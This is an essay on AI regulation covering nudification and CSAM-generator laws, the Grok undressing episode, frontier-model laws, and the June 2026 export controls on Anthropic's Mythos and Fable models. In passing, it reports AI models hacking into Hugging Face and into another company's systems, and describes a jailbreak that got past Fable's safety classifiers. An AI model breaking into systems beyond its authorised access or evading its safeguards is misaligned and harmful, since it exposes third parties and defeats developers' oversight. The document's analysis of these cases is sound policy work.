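The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent, punishable by up to two years in prison. The maximum is three years if the image shows a child. The Act covers realistic AI fakes as well as real photographs. Since May 2026, platforms that carry users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. The Act does not cover building a tool that digitally undresses people, or publishing its weights.

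The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans on AI systems to the AI Act, one covering systems that make CSAM and the other covering systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission's original proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban, and the Council and the Parliament each added a version the following March.

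A provider breaks the new rules if its system is intended to produce such images. It also breaks them if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. Those might include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering inputs and outputs. People who use the system professionally break the rules only if they set out to make the forbidden images. Making them privately is a matter for national criminal law.

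Britain has a parallel offence covering "purported intimate image generators" in section 99 of the same *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. In February 2026 the government also brought into force an offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one.

| Law | What it forbids | When a toolmaker is liable | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence on CSAM image generators | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying the tool | The tool was made or adapted for that use | Five years in prison |
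| US Take It Down Act | Publishing an intimate image without consent | Not for making the tool alone | Two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child |
| EU AI Act, as amended | Supplying a system that makes CSAM or intimate images without consent, or using one professionally to do so | The system is intended for it, or foreseeably does it without adequate safeguards | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

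The EU rule is the only one of the three that can apply to the developer of a general model who meant no harm, but it is milder, with fines instead of prison and no ban on possession. According to the regulation's preamble, the rule is proportionate because the ban on intimate images covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people, and companies whose systems have other purposes need only take reasonable precautions. *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), a brief from the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, had asked for a precise definition of consent and clear rules on who is liable. The group largely got what it asked for on consent.

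The rule is less clear for open-weight models. Open-source release does not exempt a developer from the AI Act's bans, and the preamble mentions it only as a factor in deciding what repairs a developer can reasonably make. But the bans apply to AI systems, and the Act treats a bare model as a component that becomes a system once someone adds, for example, a user interface. A developer that posts only weights might argue that it has supplied no system. It might also argue that retraining a model to remove its safeguards is a "significant technical modification" for which the developer is not responsible. That defence would be fair for a model that resists such retraining, but poor for the early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose safety filter was a separate program that users could switch off by editing a line or two of code.

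### Grok

The first large test came before most of these rules applied. Around the end of 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, found that its built-in chatbot Grok would undress people in photographs on request and post the result in public. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of CSAM images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample of sexualised pictures that appeared to show children. Some of those pictures may not meet the legal definition, but even a tenth of the number would be a lot for one product in a few weeks.

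India acted early, sending X a formal notice to stop the spread of such content. Malaysia sent notices to X on 3 January and to xAI, Grok's developer, on 8 January. On 9 January X limited image generation to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Investigations into Grok Mount* reports that Indonesia's stated reason was Grok's lack of effective safeguards against pornography based on photographs of Indonesian residents. Malaysia blocked Grok a day later. Its regulator found the companies' replies "insufficient to prevent harm or ensure legal compliance" (Fortune, 2026) and called the block "preventive and proportionate" (quoted by Marketing-Interactive). The Philippines also blocked Grok for a few days.

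Some facts suggest the block was proportionate. The regulator sent two notices before it blocked anything, and the block covered only the chatbot, not the rest of X. It was also temporary. Malaysia restored access later in January and Indonesia at the start of February, after X had promised better safeguards. But everyone in the two countries, which have more than 300 million people between them, lost a general-purpose assistant because some users abused one feature. Blocking only image editing would have been fairer, but only X could do that.

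In Britain, Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect their users from illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to have a site blocked. *X under formal UK probe over Grok’s sexualized images* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Ofcom was cautious about blocking from the first day. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) welcomed a statement by X that the Grok account could no longer make intimate images of people, but kept the case open. Reuters reporters later found that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images even when told that the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

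By autumn, Ofcom had found one fault, which X had fixed. It was a gap in the age checks on pornography and had little to do with Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, narrows the case to illegal content and records no findings yet.

*Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to Parliament from Ofcom's head of online safety, helps to explain the pace. Griffiths writes that Ofcom can start the process for a blocking order only while a breach is continuing, and that even an interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. So when X announced its fix on 15 January, it also made a block much harder to obtain. Griffiths suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent interim action itself. The present safeguards exist for good reason, since a government that can shut down a social network in a week can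 do it to silence critics. But because of them, the British process could not have stopped the images during the fortnight when most of them appeared.

The British case also targets the wrong thing, in a sense, because Ofcom could act on the sharing of the pictures on X rather than on the model that made them. *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a note by the law firm Katten, explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites, and it cannot generate pornography. The last condition would bring many of the worst tools under the Act, but under rules on pornography rather than on consent.

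The European Commission first told X to keep all its documents about Grok. In late January it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, and the investigation was still unresolved in December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". She asks whether Europe needed a new ban or only needed to enforce the law it had. The new ban does add something, because it applies to nudification apps that have no social network attached. But it also depends on enforcement, and in Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* one national regulator admitted that the division of work between national authorities and the EU's AI Office was not yet fully defined.

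French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after complaints about the deepfakes, as Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* notes. They searched X's Paris offices in February. In the United States, California's attorney general began an investigation and ordered xAI to stop, and the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them.

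The severity of the harm was much the same everywhere, so it does not explain why the responses differed. Indonesia and Malaysia already had strict laws against all online pornography and regulators who could block a service themselves, while Britain and the EU had neither. X changed Grok within two weeks, which it could do because Grok ran on X's own computers. X was under pressure from all of them at once, so it is impossible to say which measure worked.

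### What the hosting sites remove

When a model is open-weight, the company best placed to act is often the one hosting the file. Gorwa and Veale studied three hosting sites in 2023, when none had clear legal guidance about models.

In the summer of 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board. He let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post there over 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy that covered it. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, disliked the experiment but at first proposed to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let people try it with one click. The staff then decided to block it completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers who study toxic speech could have used it. Hosting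 sites can also gate a model instead of blocking it, requiring users to identify themselves or accept conditions before they download it.

GitHub, the largest site for sharing computer code, had faced the same question over hacking tools. In March 2021 the site, which Microsoft owns, removed a researcher's demonstration of how to attack Microsoft's email servers before many organisations had fixed them. Security researchers, who publish such demonstrations so that others can test their defences, protested. GitHub then rewrote its rules to allow dual-use security research but ban using the site to support ongoing attacks. It has been stricter about sexual deepfakes. It removed copies of the undressing app DeepNude in 2019, and since 2024 it has banned tools that are designed to make intimate images without consent or that encourage doing so. Both rules depend on a project's purpose and how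 its authors present it, as the British offence does.

Civitai, a marketplace for image models, had the hardest job, because many of its users came for pornography and for add-ons that imitate real people. For years it allowed both but forbade combining them, a rule that was nearly impossible to enforce because users combined them on their own computers. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies but without an order from any regulator, Civitai banned all models of real people. Two months later it blocked British visitors, citing the cost of complying with the Online Safety Act. That same month, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, whose rules forbid sexual content made without consent. However, an add-on that imitates an actress is not itself sexual content and can be used to make an innocent picture.

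These companies respond much more flexibly than courts. Within an afternoon, they can add a warning to a model, hide it from search, restrict who downloads it or delete it. But nobody elected them, they explain few of their decisions, and a payment company may pressure them to restrict more than any law requires.

### Laws against instructions

CSAM law also covers some text. In Britain it is an offence to possess a "paedophile manual", meaning advice on how to abuse children sexually. The old definition left out guides to making AI-generated abuse images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation found such guides circulating on the dark web, so the Crime and Policing Act extends the offence to them.

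Legislators have done something similar for terrorism, in two different ways. The American statute, 18 USC 842(p), dates from 1999. It forbids people to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction if they intend the information to serve a federal crime of violence, or if they know that the particular person receiving it intends such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Congress included the requirement of intent or knowledge because the Justice Department had advised in 1997 that a ban without one would probably violate the constitutional protection of speech. It is therefore legal to publish a chemistry textbook, or to publish a bomb manual merely out of curiosity.

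Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist. Since 2019 it has also been an offence to view such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison. The accused need not have any terrorist purpose, but has a defence if they had a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research. In *R v G* (2009) the House of Lords, then the highest court, narrowed the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation, which excludes street maps and train timetables. The court also held that G, a mentally ill prisoner who said he had gathered bomb-making material to annoy his guards, did not have a reasonable excuse.

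Neither law fits a general chatbot well. A soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives beforehand. OpenAI said the answers contained only public information and included warnings. Under the American statute, the company would be guilty only if it had intended a crime or known that he intended one, and nothing suggests that it did. If a user tells a chatbot that he plans to kill someone, it is harder to say whether the company "knows", since perhaps no employee reads the conversation. A developer that publishes its model's weights knows even less, because it never sees the conversation.

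Under section 58, a court would have to decide whether a model on someone's laptop is a record that contains bomb-making information. If it is, millions of people would need a reasonable excuse for having a general assistant. A court could easily avoid that result by following the Lords' reading, because having a general assistant does not call for an explanation, though having a model trained on a library of bomb manuals plainly would.

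### Built for crime, or merely able to help

The contraband approach works well for specialised tools. A model trained on abuse images has no lawful use outside authorised testing, and few people can have one by accident, so a ban on possession does almost no harm to innocent people. The ban easily passes the proportionality test even if copies survive abroad, because it lets the police act against someone who has the tool but has deleted the pictures.

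Most of this is reversed for a general model. The man in the Wisconsin case allegedly used the same Stable Diffusion that illustrators and hobbyists use. Banning possession of it would punish everyone for his conduct. The law can already punish him for the images and, once the British offence is in force, could also punish him for any adapted model. A court would ask why these less intrusive measures are not enough.

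Many real cases fall in between. Suppose a man downloads a legal model for adult pornography and trains a small add-on to draw his neighbour's ten-year-old daughter, using ordinary photographs from a birthday party. Neither file alone is illegal, and a parent might have an identical add-on for making birthday cards. The British offence covers things made for "facilitating" abuse images, so the man would be guilty if prosecutors could prove that he made the add-on for that purpose. They would have to find the proof in his messages and prompts, because it would not be in the file.

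Developers can make such combinations harder by leaving one element out of the training data. Stability AI removed most nudity from the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Many users complained that it drew human bodies badly, and they kept using the previous version. Even so, the EU's foreseeability rule can require companies to take this kind of precaution, which burdens lawful users much less than a ban would.

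Dangerous instructions are harder to leave out of a model than illegal images. A model can be a good illustrator without being able to draw naked children, but much of what makes an assistant useful to a student or a doctor is knowledge of chemistry and biology, which can also help a poisoner. The models that could do the most damage in this way are general ones, made by companies that don't want this to happen. An offence that depends on what a tool was built for won't cover any of them, however many people a misused answer might kill.

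## How do the laws on frontier AI scale duties and penalties?

Offences based on a tool's purpose don't reach the companies that build the most capable general models, so legislators have given these companies duties based on what a model might be able to do. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law, and the US federal government runs a review programme that it calls voluntary. They differ on which models to cover and even more on what should happen to a developer that doesn't comply.

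### Uses and models in the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 sorts most AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a short list of uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, scraping photographs from the internet to build face recognition databases, and reading employees' emotions at work. A longer list counts as high-risk, including screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. Companies that supply these systems must manage the risks, check the training data, keep records and make human oversight possible, though the EU voted in 2026 to postpone most of these duties until December 2027 or later. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with a machine or looking at a fake. The Act adds no duties for spam filters.

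The fines follow these tiers. A company that supplies or uses a banned system can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving the authorities misleading information.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, because the same model can filter spam and screen job applicants, uses that fall into different tiers. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Its developer must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties.

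The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause harm across the whole EU. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Training compute is only a stand-in for danger, so a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it that it considers dangerous. According to the Commission, the developer must notify it of the model, test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The same duties apply to open-source developers.

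The Act requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline. Schwab and colleagues object that without a stated period, there is no point at which a developer breaches the duty. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the large Western developers have signed, sets deadlines that depend on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious injury or damage to property. A shorter deadline for a power cut than for a death makes sense because a quick warning can still limit the damage from a power cut.

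Besides imposing fines, the Commission may ask a developer under *Article 93* of the Act to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may ask for risk reduction only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, and it may first hold a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments instead. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. But a developer that refuses to withdraw a model faces the same maximum fine, 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, as one that neglects its documentation duties.

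The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model in the first four months of enforcement. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* describes draft investigation rules that would let the Commission inspect a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it.

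### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 was signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers anyone who trains a general model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Any later training by the developer counts towards the total.

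Every developer above that line must publish basic facts when it releases a model, such as the intended uses, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, act on the results and protect the models' weights. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. If they break these rules, California's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Smaller developers have some of the same duties, but SB 53 sets no penalty for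 breaching them.

The law treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Information from a model does not count if people could find much the same thing elsewhere. This exclusion is a simple test of marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do.

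Fifty casualties is a sensible threshold for catastrophe, but it is too high for requiring reports. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. SB 53 would therefore have required OpenAI to report the break-in only if the models had deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and EU rules by Gomez and colleagues, who found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and AI regulators will need to do the same to act before the first disaster.

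New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion of damage. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines by 90%, bringing the law close to California's.

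Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles the other two. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for any state. Audits fill a gap in California's law, under which a company chooses its own safety standards and reports on whether it has met them. Because the penalty is for breaking its own framework, a developer there can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. An auditor can check whether the company kept its promises but can't make them stricter.

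In all these states, severity helps determine whether a developer has duties but has little effect on how demanding they are. A Californian developer whose model could help kill 60 people has the same duties as one whose model could help kill 60 million. Congress could override the states. Pillsbury (2026) notes a bipartisan draft from early June that would temporarily replace some state AI laws with a federal one.

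### The federal review

Also in June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which tells several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government networks and spies on foreign ones, decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers of covered models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence or penalise developers that don't give access.

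On 4 August, officials went through the resulting framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, so outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials asked for models nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

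The framework's limits on employees could be one of its most useful features, because a developer can also cause harm by using a model it has not released. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that earlier proposals often overlooked internal use, and that an unreleased model was involved in OpenAI's recent hacks. But by the time a nearly finished model is reviewed, the developer's staff may have been using it for months.

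People who disagree about regulation have objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who expects a system "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to do badly on them. There seems to be less reason to hide which kinds of model it reviews or what happens when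 a review goes badly.

The programme leaves out open-weight models, and MacCarthy uses two versions of one Meta model to show how strange this is. Muse Spark 1.1, which is closed, broke into an outside company's systems during testing. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which would put it outside the review even though Meta could never withdraw it once people had downloaded it. The programme also has no power over Chinese developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the programme "was never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese open models. The EU's rules are more consistent on open models, since open-source developers lose their exemption when a model carries systemic risk.

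MacCarthy calls the review "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses might face export controls. In June, before the framework existed, the administration had already asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. In August, the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models, according to the headline of DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), but did not name the companies taking part. If MacCarthy is right, the federal government has one very mild measure and one very harsh one, with very little between them, like the agency in Ayres and Braithwaite's example that could punish a television station only by taking it off the air.

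On 29 September the White House added another mild measure, an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of each model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. These controls go beyond what California requires, but the accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. A company that ignores it risks only embarrassment, unless the government uses export controls again.

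### Bans on capabilities, uses and outcomes

Few governments elsewhere have tried to regulate what a model can do. Schwab and colleagues studied the rules of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Britain, Brazil, India and Japan. They counted bills and official guidance as well as laws, but excluded rules on defence or national security. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 90 concern uses, 24 capabilities and 13 outcomes.

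A ban on a capability forbids any system that can do a certain thing, such as copy itself to other computers, even if nobody asks it to. A ban on a use forbids conduct, such as identifying faces in a crowd for the police. A ban on an outcome forbids a harmful result, whatever the system's design or the developer's intention.

Whether a law bans a capability, a use or an outcome affects when a government can act. An inspector can test for a capability before release, but can enforce a ban on a use or an outcome only after somebody has misused the system or suffered harm. That delay is acceptable for deepfakes but much less so for epidemics. Yet only one of the 127 prohibitions in the survey concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. About half of the bans on uses are binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. None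 of the prohibitions defines a level of capability at which it takes effect.

There are good reasons to prefer bans on uses over bans on capabilities. Bans on uses don't restrict lawful users, and they fit into criminal and consumer law that courts already understand. A ban on a capability needs a test that reliably separates a model that can help make a weapon from one that merely contains a lot of information about biology. Legislators may also have left the worst dangers to the national security laws that the survey excluded. The EU's new rule on systems that foreseeably make sexual images is one possible compromise between the two kinds of ban.

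Enforcement is weak for bans of every kind. More than half of the prohibitions do not specify who would detect a breach, and the absolute bans are the worst, with 27 of 39 naming no method of detection. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes to them.

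### One developer, five penalties

The table gives the maximum for each of five penalties that a hypothetical developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could face for four separate wrongs. The developer wilfully copies 500,000 registered books, supplies an AI system for a use that the EU bans, and neglects the EU's duties for models with systemic risk. It also breaks one promise in its published safety framework, for which California and New York each penalise it, New York for the second time. The maximums exclude any compensation for harm.

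| Wrong | How the law sets the maximum | Maximum | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilful copyright infringement, US | $150,000 per work | $75 billion | 750% |
| Banned use, EU | 7% of turnover | $700 million | 7% |
| Neglect of systemic-risk duties, EU | 3% of turnover | $300 million | 3% |
| Second breach of the RAISE Act, New York | Fixed sum | $3 million | 0.03% |
| One breach of SB 53, California | Fixed sum | $1 million | 0.01% |

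Illinois is not in the table, but its law follows the same model as the other states' laws, so fines there would presumably be similar in size. There is no official penalty for declining the federal review.

No court is likely to award the copyright maximum of $75 billion. Anthropic settled for about $3,000 a book, and at that rate the developer here would pay $1.5 billion. Even the statutory minimum of $750 a work would come to $375 million, which is more than the EU could fine the same developer for ignoring the risk that its model might help someone start an epidemic.

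The order of penalties in the table is nearly the reverse of what the severity of the harms would suggest. Copyright damages grow with the number of works infringed, but California's fine does not grow with the number of lives at risk. In the EU, the maximum fine for using AI to read employees' emotions is more than twice the maximum for neglecting a systemic risk. The Commission must consider how grave a breach is when it sets a fine, so a trivial case of emotion reading might draw a smaller fine than a serious case of neglect. But the maximum matters most in the worst cases, and the lower maximum applies to the more dangerous breach.

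California's fine is also too small to change a large company's plans. Suppose the developer promised to test a new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the tests would delay the release. If the model would add a tenth to the company's revenue, each day of delay would cost about $2.7 million in sales. A company that cared only about money would rather pay the $1 million fine than wait nine hours. The attorney general might count several violations, but even a hundred would cost at most 1 per cent of a year's revenue.

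A percentage of turnover works better than a fixed sum, because it hurts large and small companies about equally. But the fine still depends on the company's size rather than the harm. A company of thirty people with $5 million in turnover could publish a model as dangerous as a much larger competitor's. The EU would cap its fine for a banned use at $350,000, because small companies face the lower of the EU's two ceilings. SB 53 would not fine this company at all.

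### Fines before harm, damages after it

A good reply to this comparison is that copyright damages are for a wrong already done to identifiable people, whereas a frontier law punishes a failure of process, such as an unpublished framework or a late report, before anyone is harmed. Similarly, drivers who speed pay a small fine, while those who kill someone face prison and a claim from the family. SB 53 works in the same way, since its duties are "cumulative" with those in other laws and it preserves existing rights and remedies. People injured by a model could therefore still sue its developer for negligence, and the published framework would help them by showing which precautions the developer thought necessary.

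The state laws also depend less on fines than readers might infer from the table. Their main purpose is disclosure, and a company that publishes a weak framework may lose customers, investors or staff. SB 53 also protects employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. These laws require little extra of a company that already tests its models carefully, which helps to explain why California could pass one.

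But a fine for risky conduct should still bear some relation to the risk. In the first section's invented pathogen example, publishing the model would cause an expected 50 deaths. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the expected harm would be roughly $500 million. The EU's maximum fine for the $10 billion developer is of the same order of magnitude, while California's is 500 times smaller than the expected harm. Because authorities don't discover every breach, a fine has to exceed the expected harm to deter a company that considers only money.

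Liability cannot make up the difference in the worst cases. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would do $1 trillion of harm by the same measure, a hundred times the developer's annual revenue. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so beyond that point the threat of damages stops growing with the harm. Victims would also have to prove that the model made a difference, and the developer would blame the criminal who used it. If the model was open-weight, there might be no record of what the criminal asked it.

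For the gravest dangers, the power to stop a release matters more than the size of a fine. New York's legislators tried to forbid unreasonably dangerous releases for this reason. The European Commission can stop a release under Article 93, although a rich developer could defy it and pay the fine. SB 53 does not give California's attorney general a similar power, and the federal executive order expressly avoids granting one. When the US government wanted two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, it had to use export controls, which Congress designed for a different purpose.

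## What happened when the United States restricted two models over their cyber capability?

The export controls of June 2026 took two of the world's most capable AI models away from everyone, Americans included, for about eighteen days.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. When the first one appeared in April 2026, the company kept it from the public. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave it to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more, so that they could repair their software before criminals found the same flaws. Anthropic calls this programme Project Glasswing.

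On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company gave Claude Mythos 5, which has few safeguards, only to vetted Glasswing partners, and released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

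Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak on a call with the White House about another matter, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

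The next day, a Friday, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, by the company's account, officials called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and mentioned only a "national security threat". At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

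Amazon's report set off the order, but some officials already wanted one. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, that would get Mythos, and the administration had approved it. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the firm off when officials asked, according to a source close to the company. But Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

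### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, a presidential adviser, published the administration's account on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had declined, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". Sacks argued that the jailbreak gave the public a way to use Mythos's hacking abilities, and that a working cyberweapon was not a minor matter. An official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway.

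Anthropic agreed that it had known about the jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, argues that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks. Anthropic had aimed to make them either narrow or very hard to find, and it considered this one narrow. It said it had seen the technique reveal only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

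The two accounts differ less than they seem to. In both, Anthropic argued on Friday that the jailbreak was not serious. Both models were still running when the 90 minutes ended, so Anthropic did decline to withdraw Fable at once. It is unclear whether Anthropic also declined to repair Fable, and a company could hardly have repaired it in 90 minutes.

Accounts of the launch also differ. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable and approved its release. The company's source in the Axios account said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and nobody had objected.

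### Eight other models

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested whether other models could do the same. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

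Anthropic had a stake in this result, but others had reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that Amazon's findings were not unique to Anthropic's models.

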